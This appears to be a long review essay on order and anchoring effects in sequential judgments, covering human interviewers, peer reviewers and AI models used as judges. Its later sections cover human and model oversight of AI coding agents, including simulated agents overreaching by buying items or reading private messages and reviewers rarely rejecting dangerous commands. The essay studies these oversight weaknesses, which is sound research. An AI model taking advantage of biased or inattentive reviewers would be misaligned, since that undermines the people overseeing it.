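Unlike the people rating faces, the loan officers tended to alternate between approving and rejecting, and the two-stage account explains only part of this. Approved files are better than rejected ones on average, so the coefficient on the previous decision combines a pull towards the last answer with a push away from the last file. But this push, or contrast, may not explain all of the alternation, because Chen and colleagues found no reliable effect of the previous file's quality. The officers also knew that roughly a third of the files were bad and may have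 expected bad ones to turn up regularly, whereas the people rating faces had no such figure in mind.

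## Interviews, speed dates and contests: contrast and assimilation in scores

Chen and colleagues could not measure the quality of an asylum claim or loan file well enough to rule out contrast. Interviews allow a better test, because several evaluators often assess the same candidate separately, and their ratings can be checked against each other. Radbruch and Schiprowski (2025), in *Interview Sequences and the Formation of Subjective Assessments*, studied two selection processes of this kind and found that evaluators rated a candidate lower when the other candidates they interviewed were stronger. The candidate immediately before had an especially large influence.

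### Two selection processes

The larger process selects university students in Germany for a government-funded study grant. About 48 candidates attend each two-day workshop. Each candidate has two one-to-one interviews and leads a group discussion, with a different evaluator for each. The smaller process selects new hires for a large consulting company, where candidates typically have three interviews in a day. The reversal rates in the table come from the formula given earlier.

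| | Study grant | Consulting company |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews | 29,466 | 8,423 |
| Candidates per evaluator | 12 over two days | Usually 3 in one day |
| Rating scale | 1 to 10 (8 or more is a yes) | 1 to 3 (3 is a yes) |
| Share of yes votes | 37% | 31% |
| Change in the chance of a yes after a yes | −5.6 points | −12.7 points |
| Reversal rate | 2.6% | 5.4% |

The order of candidates is close to random. At the grant workshops, candidates and evaluators get ID numbers more or less by lot, and a fixed timetable uses the numbers to pair them and set their time slots. The company's personnel department draws up its own schedule, but in both processes Radbruch and Schiprowski found no sign that one candidate's strength predicted the next one's. Neither process has a quota for the day or the workshop.

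Radbruch and Schiprowski measured a candidate's quality by averaging the ratings from the other two evaluators. Those evaluators met the candidate at a different time and after different people, so the same predecessor could not have influenced them. The measure is noisy, since its correlation with the evaluator's own rating is only 0.36 for the grant and 0.25 for the company, but it doesn't depend on the evaluator being tested for bias. The researchers also registered their main analysis of the grant data before they saw those data.

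### How much the previous candidate matters

Candidates received considerably lower ratings when they followed someone strong. In the grant interviews, having a predecessor who was one standard deviation better lowered a candidate's rating about a quarter as much as being one standard deviation worse themselves. At the consulting company, the fraction was nearly half.

These losses affected who was selected, even though every candidate had three assessments. Two of the three could come straight after another candidate's interview. Each time that previous candidate had received a yes, the next candidate's chance of winning a grant fell by 4.3 percentage points, from an average of 25 percent, and the chance of a job offer fell by 6 to 7 points, from an average of 29 percent.

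The grant programme tells evaluators to settle their ratings only after they have seen every candidate. They seem to make some adjustments at that stage, because later candidates also affected the ratings of earlier ones. But the previous candidate still had about three times as much influence as the average other candidate.

The effect faded as evaluators saw more people. In the grant interviews, a yes lowered the chance of another yes by about 10 percentage points in the second and third interviews, but by only about 3 points in the last three. This largely explains why the effect was bigger at the consulting company, where the sequence ends after three candidates. Experience from earlier workshops or interview days and extra interviewer training made no difference. Asylum judges, by contrast, alternated less after years of experience.

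Breaks may also have reduced the effect. In the grant interviews, it was about half as large when an hour or more separated the two candidates, and close to zero when a night separated them.

### A benchmark from memory

Radbruch and Schiprowski explain these results with a model in which evaluators compare each candidate with a benchmark made up of earlier candidates they remember. In simplified form, the evaluator's impression is

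impression = *q* + *σ*(*q* − *b*)

where *q* is the candidate's quality as the evaluator perceives it, *b* is the benchmark, and *σ* is how much the difference between them matters. In the full model, *σ* is larger when the difference is more striking. The benchmark is a weighted average of the earlier candidates, with more weight on those who are more recent or more similar to the current one.

Suppose an evaluator sees a candidate of quality 5 and then one of quality 9. If the more recent candidate gets three quarters of the weight, the benchmark is 8. If *σ* is 0.3, a third candidate of quality 7 then seems like a 6.7. If the first two had come in the opposite order, the benchmark would have been 6 and the third candidate would have seemed like a 7.3. On the grant programme's scale, that difference could easily decide a borderline vote.

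The weights must add up to one, so remembering one candidate more strongly means remembering the others less. The model therefore predicts that the previous candidate's influence depends on who came before them, which a simpler contrast effect would not predict.

The grant data fit this prediction in two ways. Radbruch and Schiprowski compared the influence of the previous candidate with that of the candidate two back, when each had been interviewed 45 to 90 minutes earlier. The previous candidate had more influence, presumably because no other interview had come in between. They also measured how similar candidates were in gender, field of study, migration background and whether their parents had been to university. A yes for the previous candidate lowered the current candidate's chances by about 8 points if the previous candidate was more similar to them than the candidate two back was,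 but by only about 2 points if the candidate two back was more similar.

### Contrast or the gambler's fallacy?

The simple urn model fits these results poorly. The previous candidate's quality still mattered when the previous vote was held fixed, and Radbruch and Schiprowski found no evidence in either process that two approvals had a stronger effect than one.

The graded version of the gambler's fallacy is harder to reject, because it also predicts that a better candidate will lower expectations for the next. The consulting company scored cognitive and non-cognitive skills separately, which allows one test. If evaluators expected someone weaker overall, a predecessor who was good at analysis should have lowered the next candidate's leadership score as much as their analysis score. But the predecessor's cognitive skills lowered the next cognitive score nearly three times as much as the predecessor's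 other skills did. The non-cognitive scores showed a similar but smaller difference, which could be due to chance.

The gambler's fallacy might also explain why a similar predecessor has more influence, which weakens similarity as evidence for contrast. In Gold and Hester's experiment, people expected a reversal much less after a change of coin, so a believer in the fallacy might well keep separate expectations for, say, male engineers and female lawyers. That person would react most to a similar predecessor, as contrast also predicts. But the fallacy does not easily explain why the expectation would weaken because the candidate two back was an even closer match. Grant evaluators had also read each day's files the evening before, so they already had some idea of how strong the next candidate was. That should leave less room for a feeling that a weak one was due.

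Learning what standard to apply doesn't explain the results well either, since the order of earlier candidates mattered and experience from earlier workshops didn't.

So contrast is the better explanation for these interviews, although nobody asked the evaluators for forecasts. This finding makes contrast a more plausible cause of alternation among asylum judges, who also reacted most when two applicants came from the same country. It also fits Graeber and Enke's guess about the judges and loan officers. The cause remains uncertain for umpires, who make a call in a moment and have much less to compare.

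### Balancing the day's scores

*Daily Horizons* (Simonsohn and Gino, 2013), an older study of interviews, reached a different conclusion. It analysed 9,323 interviews in which 31 interviewers at an American business school scored applicants from 1 to 5. The interviewers saw between four and five applicants on an average day. When the average score of the earlier applicants that day was one point higher, the next applicant's score was about 0.1 points lower. After a set of applicants one standard deviation stronger than average, the next one would have needed about 30 more points on the GMAT, the standard business school entrance test, to make up the loss.

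Simonsohn and Gino attribute this to *narrow bracketing*, in which interviewers treat each day as a separate batch and try to give it a normal spread of scores, as if they had set themselves a daily quota. As evidence, they note that the effect grew during the day, as interviewers had fewer chances left to even out their scores. They also found no clear effect on the five scores for qualities such as communication and teamwork, where they would have expected contrast to be strongest.

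Both findings run opposite to Radbruch and Schiprowski's, but the two studies measured different things. Simonsohn and Gino used the average of everyone seen so far that day, while the fading effect in the grant interviews comes only from the previous candidate. Radbruch and Schiprowski also found that a rise of one standard deviation in the other candidates' average quality lowered a rating about as much as the same rise in the previous candidate's quality. They accept that an informal target for yes votes could explain the influence of the average. An evaluator could plausibly compare each candidate with the last one during the interviews and even out the scores afterwards, but the two studies' findings on the separate scores still conflict.

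The business school data came through Gino. Doubts about data in some of her other papers led her co-authors to check their joint work. In 2023, Simonsohn wrote on the website Many Co-Authors that he had examined the original files and had so far found no sign of tampering.

### Speed dates and share prices

People at speed-dating events meet a series of partners and say yes or no to each. In *Contrast Effects in Sequential Decisions*, Bhargava and Fisman (2014) found that people were less likely to say yes after meeting a more attractive partner. Only recent partners mattered, which is evidence against the explanation that people were limiting themselves to a quota of yeses. The effect came almost entirely from men. It was stronger for partners of moderate attractiveness, the borderline cases, and weakened somewhat as people met more partners.

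The effect in the stock market was similarly brief. Hartzmark and Shue found that investors' reactions to a company's results depended on the previous day's news, but not detectably on news from two or three days before. The distortion in the share price disappeared over the next 50 trading days, as we would expect if investors had misjudged the results and gradually corrected themselves.

### Contests where scores seem to follow the last one

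Studies of contests have reported the opposite. Lysann Damisch, Thomas Mussweiler and Henning Plessner found in 2006 that gymnasts at the 2004 Olympics got higher scores when the gymnast before them had performed well. Lionel Page and Katie Page studied the *Idol* television singing contests in 2010. *Sequential Effects in Judgements of Attractiveness* (Kramer, Jones and Sharma, 2013) summarises their result as singers being more likely to get a poor evaluation after a weak contestant than after a strong one.

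In Olympic diving, the order of events can make scores appear to show assimilation. Kramer (2017), in *Sequential effects in Olympic synchronized diving scores*, collected 3,872 scores from the eight finals held in 2012 and 2016. Divers attempt harder dives in later rounds and make more mistakes, so high scores bunch together at the start of a final and low ones at the end. Across whole finals, the correlations between each score and the same judge's previous score were therefore all positive, ranging from 0.04 to 0.29. Within single rounds, the correlation was negative in six of the eight finals and about zero in the other two.

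The negative correlations that Kramer takes as strong evidence of contrast may also be mostly an artifact of the short rounds. A round has only eight dives, so by the same arithmetic as for a shuffled set of files, judges with no bias would show a correlation of roughly −0.14, compared with the average of −0.21 over the eight finals.

The gap between those two figures could easily be chance, because the 3,872 scores come from only eight random diving orders. A computer draws the order before the first round and the pairs keep it for the rest of the final, so a weak pair that follows a strong one does so in every round and in front of all 11 judges. The data also include no measure of how good each dive was apart from the judges' own scores. The diving data are therefore weak evidence for contrast and no evidence for assimilation.

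### Why the results differ

A common explanation for the split is that a judge who thinks of two athletes as alike looks for further similarities and scores them alike, while a judge who thinks of them as different looks for differences. Damisch and colleagues tested this by telling people that two gymnasts came from the same country or from different ones. The second score moved towards the first when the nationalities matched and away from it when they differed. In the laboratory, Kramer and colleagues also found more assimilation between two faces of the same sex.

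The interview results contradict this, since contrast was strongest when the previous candidate was similar. Similarity may determine how much attention people pay to the previous case, but not whether their next score moves toward or away from it.

The type of answer doesn't explain the split either. Contrast appears in yes-or-no dating choices, but also in ratings from 1 to 10 in the grant interviews and from 1 to 5 at the business school. People who judged faces as attractive or unattractive, however, tended to repeat their previous answer. Whether the person has just given an answer may matter more. In a 2021 British experiment described by Medical Xpress (2024), people looked at one face without rating it and then rated another. Their ratings moved away from the first face, which fits the earlier finding that people are pulled towards their last answer and pushed away from the last thing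 they saw. But interviewers commonly note a provisional rating after each candidate and still show contrast overall.

Differences in running order are probably a large part of the answer for contests. If organisers place performers of similar ability next to each other, good scores will follow good scores even when the judges are fair. Kramer chose diving because its order doesn't depend on rankings. A general advantage for certain positions would have a similar effect, and Page and Page found one for singers who appeared first or last. The gymnastics finding may also not be very robust, because Kurt Rotthoff found no influence of the previous gymnast at the 2009 world championships.

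The field studies with a near-random order and a separate measure of quality mostly point to contrast. There are few such studies, and Radbruch and Schiprowski's is by far the most informative. The experiment on nationality also shows that assimilation can occur when people judge performances. Still, the gymnastics and *Idol* results alone would understate the chance that repetition in a reviewer's log reflects grouped cases.

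### An earlier verdict on the same item

In all of these studies, the previous decision was about somebody else. When authors revise and resubmit their work, the previous verdict is about the same item, and the main worry is that reviewers will anchor on it. A similar situation is common at scientific conferences, where reviewers can change their scores after the authors reply, but few do. At NeurIPS 2016, a leading machine learning conference, under 10 percent of reviews changed in score. Either the replies were unconvincing or the reviewers were anchored on their original scores.

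*Testing for Reviewer Anchoring in Peer Review* (Liu, Jecmen and colleagues, 2023) reports a randomised trial of whether reviewers stay anchored to their first scores when they revise them. In the trial, 108 computer science researchers reviewed an invented paper whose main result appeared in an animated chart. Half saw the chart working, and half saw it stuck on its first frame, which made the result look far weaker. After the second group gave their scores, the experimenter blamed a technical fault, had them reload the page and invited them to revise. If they were anchored, their revised scores should have stayed below those of the people who saw the working chart from the start.

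| Average score | Frozen chart | Same reviewers, after the fix | Working chart from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall, out of 10 | 5.5 | 5.9 | 6.0 |
| Quality of the evidence, out of 4 | 1.9 | 2.4 | 2.4 |

Liu and colleagues found no significant anchoring, even though 28 of the 54 reviewers in the frozen-chart group changed none of their scores. A reviewer who leaves a score alone is therefore not necessarily anchored. The result is fairly convincing for the quality of the evidence, which the chart affected most directly. Those scores recovered fully, and the margin of error excludes a gap as large as the original one. The result is much less convincing for the overall scores, because the frozen chart had lowered them by only half a point and the margin of error is wide enough to include no recovery at all.

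Someone else's verdict may have more influence, especially if the reviewer learns of it before reading. *Prior and Prejudice* (Stelmakh, Shah and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment in which 133 novice reviewers, mostly graduate students, each reviewed one of 19 machine learning papers. About half of them saw in a checklist on the first page that NeurIPS had rejected the paper in 2019. They scored it 0.78 points lower out of 10 than reviewers of the same papers who did not see this, with a margin of error from 0.24 to 1.30. They were no less confident in their scores.

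That can matter a great deal for a borderline paper. Stelmakh and colleagues cite figures from another conference, ICML 2012, where papers averaging 2.67 out of 4 were six times as likely to be accepted as papers averaging 2.33. With three reviewers, the average drops by that much if one of them takes off a single point.

It is less clear whether the lower scores were a mistake. Rejected papers are presumably worse on average, so a reviewer who knows of a rejection has some reason to expect less. But the experimenters had assigned the note at random, so it gave no information about a particular paper's quality, and the reviewers could read the whole paper. Stelmakh and colleagues suggest several possible causes besides anchoring, including deference to reviewers who seem more experienced. Other reviewers can have a strong influence. In a 2019 experiment, Misha Teplitskiy and colleagues showed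 medical school faculty invented scores attributed to other reviewers of the same grant applications, and 47 percent changed their own scores, nearly always towards the invented ones. However, grant reviewers are supposed to reach agreement, so some may have changed their scores without changing their minds about the application.

The two trials on papers differ in too many ways to show that other people's verdicts are harder to set aside than one's own. Liu and colleagues blamed the weak result on a technical fault so that reviewers would have no reason to hold it against the authors. In most resubmissions, the authors made the original mistake themselves, and a reviewer who remembers it may trust the corrected version less.

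## AI models as reviewers: tests of order and of earlier verdicts

Researchers can run experiments on an AI judge that would be impossible with an asylum judge or a loan officer. A model normally carries nothing over from one conversation to the next, so it can decide the same cases hundreds of times in different orders. Researchers can also change the earlier verdicts shown to the model and leave everything else the same.

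Earlier cases can influence a model's answer only if they are in its *context*, the text it receives before answering. They often are, because developers save money by sending many cases in one conversation with a single set of instructions.

### Thirty research proposals in 200 orders

In *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges*, Li and Ding (2026) had three AI judges accept or reject 30 research proposals. The judges were Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. Each judge rated all 30 proposals one after another in a single conversation. Li and Ding did this 200 times, randomly shuffling the order each time, so each judge made 6,000 decisions.

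Gemini accepted 73.0 percent of the research proposals that followed a rejection and 66.6 percent of those that followed an acceptance, a gap of 6.4 percentage points (margin of error 3.9 to 8.9).

Some of this gap could appear without any bias, because the 30 items were a fixed set. The formula for shuffled files gives a gap of 1/29, or 3.4 points, for a judge that never changes its answer to an item. Gemini's answers varied from batch to batch, so the fixed set should account for less than that. Differences in strictness between batches have the opposite effect, making a judge seem to repeat itself. Because of these two effects, the raw gap is only a rough measure of bias.

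Li and Ding deal with both problems by fitting a statistical model to each judge's decisions:

log odds of acceptance = *θ* + *β*₁*Y*₁ + *β*₂*Y*₂ + *β*₃*Y*₃ + *γF* + *u*

The log odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of acceptance to the chance of rejection, so zero means an even chance. *θ* is the judge's view of the current item's quality. *Y*₁ is 1 if the judge accepted the previous item and 0 if it didn't, and *Y*₂ and *Y*₃ are the same for the items two and three back. *F* is 1 only for the first item in a batch, and *u* is how lenient the judge was in that batch. Each item has its own *θ*, based on 200 ratings, so the model in effect compares an item with itself in different orders, which removes the false gap caused by the fixed set.

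The previous decision had a negative effect in all three judges, so all of them tended to alternate. They differed in how far back the influence went and in how they treated the first item:

| | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5.4-mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share accepted | 68.6% | 67.5% | 56.7% |
| Earlier decisions with a clear effect | The last one | The last one and the one three back | Each of the last three |
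| Effect of coming first | Not clearly different from zero | Borderline | Strongly positive |

For Gemini, *β*₁ is −0.529, so an item with a 50 percent chance of acceptance after a rejection would have a 37 percent chance after an acceptance. This drop is about twice the raw gap, probably because the raw gap includes many clear-cut items and because varying strictness hides some of the alternation. An item with a 95 percent chance after a rejection would drop only to 92 percent, but the formula itself makes the effect smaller for clear cases, so this isn't separate evidence that borderline cases are more vulnerable.

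Claude alternated more. If it had an even chance of accepting an item after three rejections, it would accept the same item 26 percent of the time after accepting only the latest of the three earlier items, 15 percent after accepting all three, and 87 percent if the item came first in the batch. When Li and Ding used Claude's estimates to simulate a batch of six equally good items, the simulated judge accepted the first 91 percent of the time, the second 42 percent and the rest slightly more than half the time. With Gemini's estimates, all six acceptance rates were between 66 and 70 percent.

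The formula also predicted new data well. Li and Ding collected another 100 batches and checked how often each judge followed one kind of decision with another, up to three items later. Of the 36 frequencies, 34 fell within the predicted ranges.

The formula cannot show why the judges alternated, because it includes the previous rating but not the previous item's quality, and accepted items are better on average. A judge could be reacting to its own "accept", or the next item could look weak beside a strong one. Li and Ding could probably have separated these explanations by comparing batches where a judge accepted an item with batches where it rejected the same item. Huang and colleagues did something similar by including both the previous rating and the previous face's value in one equation.

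*Judged in Company* (2026) describes a more direct test, which edits the earlier verdicts and the neighbouring items' texts separately. Replacing only the verdicts changed 7 to 23 percent of decisions on the item under review, and replacing only the texts changed 9 to 26 percent. Shuffling the model's own earlier verdicts among the neighbouring items changed 5 to 19 percent, although the number of each kind of verdict stayed the same, so it also matters which verdict goes with which text. These percentages measure how often decisions changed, not whether models tend to repeat or alternate verdicts.

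### Recorded decisions and facts have opposite effects

Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions*, measured the direction in which past cases' facts and recorded decisions each shift a model's decision on a new request. The models decided requests for refunds, insurance payments and similar claims under written policies. With each request, a model saw three past cases, each with its facts and usually a recorded decision. The researchers kept the request the same and changed either the facts or the recorded decisions of the past cases.

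One customer wanted a refund from the games shop Steam for a game bought nine days earlier and played for three hours. An update had removed a feature the shop had advertised. The policy guarantees refunds only for games played for less than two hours, but allows discretion in other cases. Researchers gave the model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash this request along with three similar past cases that the policy gave good reason to deny. DeepSeek rejected the request in all six tries when the record showed that the shop had denied those cases, and approved it in all six when the researchers changed the recorded decisions to "approve".

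The main experiment used 65 requests under nine real policies, which the researchers had paraphrased. All the requests were borderline for DeepSeek, which had approved each one in some of four earlier tries and rejected it in others. For every request, one of the researchers wrote three past cases that deserved approval and three that deserved denial, by changing a few details of the request itself. The table shows how often DeepSeek approved the requests:

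| Recorded decision on the past cases | Past cases that deserved approval | Past cases that deserved denial |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | 44.1% | 73.6% |
| None shown | 33.1% | 59.2% |
| Deny | 5.6% | 28.7% |

Changing the recorded decisions from "deny" to "approve" raised approval by 38.5 percentage points in the left column and 44.9 in the right, or 41.7 on average. The facts of the neighboring cases had the opposite effect. With no recorded decisions, DeepSeek approved requests 26.2 points less often next to cases that deserved approval than next to cases that deserved denial. In OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, the same change in recorded decisions raised approval by 32.7 points, and the same change in facts lowered it by 21.0. The researchers tested Claude Haiku 5.5 only on invented policies and only for the effect of recorded decisions, which was 30.9 points.

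In an accurate archive the facts and decisions agree, so their influences partly cancel out. DeepSeek approved 44.1 percent of requests next to correctly approved cases and 28.7 percent next to correctly denied ones. An analyst who saw only accurate records would miss the two much larger influences behind this 15-point difference and conclude that the model had a moderate tendency to follow precedent.

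In a test on the invented policies, letting DeepSeek reason before answering reduced the effect of the recorded decisions from 55.1 points to 37.5. Reasoning also made the model much stricter. When it was shown no past cases, its approval rate fell from 54 percent to 25. This added strictness may explain part of the drop in the effect of the recorded decisions.

### Were the facts correcting mistakes?

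The model might have been using good judgment when it responded to the facts of past cases. This customer had exceeded the limit, which is more obvious when the request appears next to those of three customers who had played for less than two hours. If past cases helped the model notice real weaknesses in requests, they should mainly have lowered approval of those that deserved denial.

To check this, three people judged 40 of the 65 requests from the written policy alone, then agreed on a final answer for each. They approved 19, denied 20, and decided that the remaining one lacked enough information. The facts lowered DeepSeek's approval rate by 24.6 points for requests the people approved and 23.3 points for those they denied. So the past cases moved the model away from the human answer about as much as towards it.

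With so few requests, the true difference between the two groups could be as large as about 25 points in either direction. But the drop among requests that people would approve is clear, and it is hard to call that a correction.

Yao and colleagues think this result leaves two explanations. One is a contrast effect, in which strong past cases lead the model to judge the next case by a higher standard. The other is that the model treats whatever the request lacks compared with those cases as a weakness, whether or not the policy makes it decisive. A good test would use past cases that deserved approval under a rule unrelated to anything the request lacks. Approval would still fall if the cause were contrast, but would not change under the other explanation. The researchers have not run that test.

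Older evidence also points towards contrast. In *AI Can Be Cognitively Biased*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) had models rate how well passages of text answered a search query, from 0 to 3. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the smaller of two Llama 2 models gave moderately relevant passages lower scores after highly relevant passages than after irrelevant ones. The larger Llama 2 model did so only in the shortest batches and showed the reverse in the longest. These models are now obsolete, and the experiment did not separate the effect of the earlier passages from the effect of the scores the models had given them. *Cognitive Bias in Decision-Making with LLMs* (Echterhoff, Liu and colleagues, 2024) included a test for sequential bias in college admissions decisions.

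### Less similar cases, and cases in the same conversation

In a queue of unrelated proposals, the previous case is rarely a near-copy of the current one. Yao and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with past cases they had written for a different request under the same policy. Changing the recorded decisions raised approval by 9.0 points (margin of error 0.0 to 16.5), compared with 42.7 points for near-copies in the same run. The effect of the facts changed much less, from −29.0 points with near-copies to −22.3.

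When the cases were less similar, their facts influenced DeepSeek more than their recorded decisions did. Judging from the published averages, it approved requests about 7 percentage points less often next to correctly approved cases than next to correctly denied ones. With near-copies, it approved them about 17 points more often. Facts and recorded decisions together can therefore produce either repetition or alternation, depending on how similar the cases are. Among grant interviewers, greater similarity strengthened contrast instead, but the previous candidate was never a near-copy of the current one.

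Recorded decisions also had less effect on requests that the model always decided the same way when shown no past cases. In another test with the less similar cases, the effect was 13.1 points on requests that DeepSeek sometimes approved and sometimes denied when shown no past cases, and about zero on those it always denied. The estimate was 9.8 points on requests it always approved, but this could be due to chance.

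In all of these tests, the model read about decisions that someone else had apparently made. An experiment in an appendix comes closer to a reviewer working through a queue. DeepSeek decided three clear-cut cases, all deserving approval or all deserving denial, and then a borderline request in the same conversation. It decided all the clear-cut cases correctly. Its approval rate for the borderline request was 9.4 points lower after three approvals than after three denials, but the margin of error runs from −26.8 to 5.4. The result did not meet the standard the researchers had set in advance.

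This is weak evidence by itself, since it covers only 32 requests with four tries each, but it agrees with Li and Ding's result, which is based on far more decisions. Neither experiment separates the effect of the model's own verdicts from the effect of the facts of the cases. But if a model's own verdicts affect it the way recorded ones do, the test with less similar cases suggests that it would alternate because the contrast with the previous case's facts outweighs a weaker tendency to copy the verdict.

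### An earlier score for the same item

A model that reviews a revised item may see the previous version's score. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, tested how much the earlier score affects the new one. Eight models scored 20 texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. In one version of the test, the researchers also told the models that the text was a revision, which attempt it was, and what score it had received before. They had picked that score at random from below the pass mark and had not changed the text, so the score carried no information about quality.

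Seven of the eight models gave lower scores when given this information. The average drop ranged from 0.03 points for Llama 3.3 70B to 0.71 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Claude's acceptance rate fell by 22 percentage points and GPT-4.1's by 14.

Anchoring implies that a lower earlier score should pull the new one down further, but the evidence for this is mixed. For one piece of creative writing, GPT-4.1 gave an average of 5.00 with no extra information, 4.80 when told only that the text was a revision, and 4.36 when also shown the attempt number and an earlier score. It made almost no difference whether the earlier score was 1.0 or 3.9. For one summary, however, each extra point in the earlier score raised the new one by about 0.27 points. The models may therefore have been reacting partly to the size of the earlier score and partly to being told that the text had failed before. All the earlier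 scores were failing ones, so the experiment did not test whether a high score would raise the ratings.

The researchers also used real data from a system that checks whether business messages follow the rules. They asked GPT-4.1 to reclassify 222 messages that an older model had got wrong. It corrected 21.6 percent of them when it saw no earlier verdict, but only 11.3 percent when it saw the older model's wrong answer and a note that this was a repeat attempt. In a separate set, GPT-4.1 classified 167 messages correctly without an earlier verdict, but switched to the wrong answer on 17 of them when it saw a false verdict. An instruction to disregard earlier verdicts prevented the average loss of accuracy in this second set, but a similar instruction did not reduce the drop in scores for the summary.

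### A long run of earlier answers

Temkit (2026), in *AMEL*, tested whether a one-sided history of answers affects the next one. Twelve models judged whether code was ready for use, whether a forum comment was appropriate and whether a meal was healthy. Each of the 63 test items appeared either in a new conversation or after 5 to 50 earlier questions whose answers were mostly "yes", mostly "no" or evenly split.

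In 15.3 percent of the combinations, a model's most common answer over ten tries differed from the answer it usually gave in a new conversation. The shift was more than twice as large on items where the model had been most uncertain as on those where it had always given the same answer. The 15.3 percent includes the balanced histories, so it is not a reversal rate. The most common of ten answers can also change by chance when a model is nearly evenly split on an item.

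It is unclear which way the answers moved. Temkit writes in the introduction that a history pulls the model towards its prevailing answer. But the formula in the paper implies that models answered "no" about 11 percentage points less often after a mostly-"no" history than in a new conversation. In an appendix example, too, a model that had rejected five comments in every try approved all of them after a run of rejections. By the same formula, "yes" became about 10 points more common after a balanced history and 5 points more common after a mostly-"yes" one. If that is right, any history made the models more lenient, and they also leaned slightly towards the opposite of its prevailing answer. Until someone resolves the contradiction, the study is stronger evidence that earlier answers affect later ones than of the direction of the effect.

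Temkit also reports that five one-sided answers had the same effect wherever they came among 50. But in the two small models used for this test, 50 balanced answers shifted the results by almost exactly as much, so the five one-sided answers seem to have added very little in any position. The test therefore shows almost nothing about whether position matters, and it is very weak evidence against the strong influence of the latest decision in Li and Ding's experiment. The shift was much smaller when Temkit replaced the balanced history with 50 trivia questions, which means that the earlier judgments caused more of it than the length of the conversation did.

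### What the results show about models but not about people

These experiments are good evidence that an AI judge's verdict can depend on the earlier cases and verdicts in its context, especially when the case is borderline. The direction of the effect varied. Models tended to alternate their verdicts when they judged a series of different research proposals, to copy the recorded verdicts on near-identical cases, and to mark an item down when they learned that it had failed before. Models also differed from one another, as Gemini and Claude did in how they treated the first item, so a developer can't assume that a new model will behave like the previous one.

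The results apply most directly to tools in which a second model approves or rejects an agent's actions. That model's earlier decisions may influence its next one if they are in its context. Starting a new conversation for each proposal, without that history, prevents this.

Some of the models' patterns resemble those found in people, but this may not make the models good stand-ins for human reviewers. Gemini's raw gap of 6.4 points is close to the 5.6 points among grant interviewers, and people who rated faces also moved towards the previous rating and away from the previous face. But the size of such a gap depends heavily on how many borderline cases a study includes, so similar numbers can be a coincidence. Models may have picked up some human habits from the writing they learn from. They also learn to continue patterns in the text they receive, which could produce similar behaviour for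 a different reason.

Memory also works differently in models. Breaks seem to weaken the influence of earlier cases on people, but if a developer pauses a model's conversation overnight and resumes it with the same text, the earlier cases are just as available to the model. A model has no supervisor to impress and no shift to finish, so researchers cannot use it to learn how those pressures affect people.

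Li and Ding's 18,000 decisions came from three models, so they are more like the records of three reviewers than of thousands. None of the experiments gave people the same sequences as the models. The people who judged the refund and claim requests for Yao and colleagues saw each one without any past cases, so their answers can serve as a standard for the model but don't show how past cases would have influenced them.

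## People approving AI proposals: what is known and what order could change

Researchers know a fair amount about how often people approve AI proposals and something about why, but almost nothing about whether one decision affects the next.

### How often people approve

Earlier in 2026, Anthropic reported that users accepted 93 percent of Claude Code's permission prompts. By August the figure was 97 percent, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Users may have become less careful, the agent may have improved, or the mix of prompts may have changed. The same users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude Code proposes, so they don't approve everything by reflex.

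A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, because most of the commands are probably harmless. An experiment with 1,053 paid testers provides better evidence. During each tester's coding session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 percent) rejected it. Auto mode, in which a second model reviews the agent's actions, blocked 89 percent of the same commands.

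Anthropic had an interest in this result, since it was about to make auto mode the default. The testers were not working on their own projects, where they would have had more to lose. But they knew someone was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful.

The testers caught about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. The simple urn model predicts the opposite, that people should be quicker to reject a command after a long run of harmless ones. The decline fits habit, tiredness or growing trust better. It also fits the graded version of the fallacy, in which people expect long streaks to continue.

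The decline is still weak evidence about the effect of order. Anthropic doesn't explain how it chose when to show the dangerous command, so the testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start. And because nearly all of their earlier decisions were presumably approvals, the decline can't show how a recent rejection would affect the next decision.

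In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people who don't work in software supervised a simulated assistant through one day of 18 actions. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying an airport lounge pass or reading private messages. One group decided on every action, and another decided only on those that a model had flagged, which included those seven. A third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, and saw prompts only where they had chosen "ask".

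| Group | Overreaching actions approved at a prompt | Overreaching actions that went ahead, with or without a prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Decided on every action | 40.3% (96 of 238) | 40.3% |
| Decided on flagged actions | 46.1% (142 of 308) | 46.1% |
| Set rules first | 66.8% (133 of 199) | 60.4% (148 of 245) |

The 66.8 percent figure is not directly comparable with the other two because people who strongly objected to a kind of action could choose "never", and then no prompt appeared for them to reject. The last column avoids this problem by counting all the overreaching actions, and the gap there is smaller but still present. Yan's comparison of approvals at prompts was also exploratory, and it can't show why people who had set rules approved more.

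These rates are much lower than Claude Code's because they cover only actions that nobody had requested. In the group that decided on everything, people approved 94 percent of the actions that the task required. Between 21 and 35 percent of them approved each overreaching action, except a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which 88 percent approved. People disagreed about the other six, so these were borderline cases, where order should matter most.

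Yan showed the actions in two orders, which would allow a rough test of whether order affects approval. In one order, all seven overreaching actions came straight after an action the task required. In the other, four of them came straight after another overreaching action. Yan adjusted for the order but didn't report whether approval rates differed between the two orders, or whether a person's previous decision affected the next one.

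The study's records might not be enough to answer the question either. Among people who decided on everything, the decision before those four actions would have been an approval about 94 percent of the time in one order and 31 percent in the other. If an approval made another approval 5 percentage points less likely on the next decision, approval rates for the four actions would differ by only about 3 points between the two orders. With 34 people in the group, chance could produce a gap several times that size.

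### Why people keep approving

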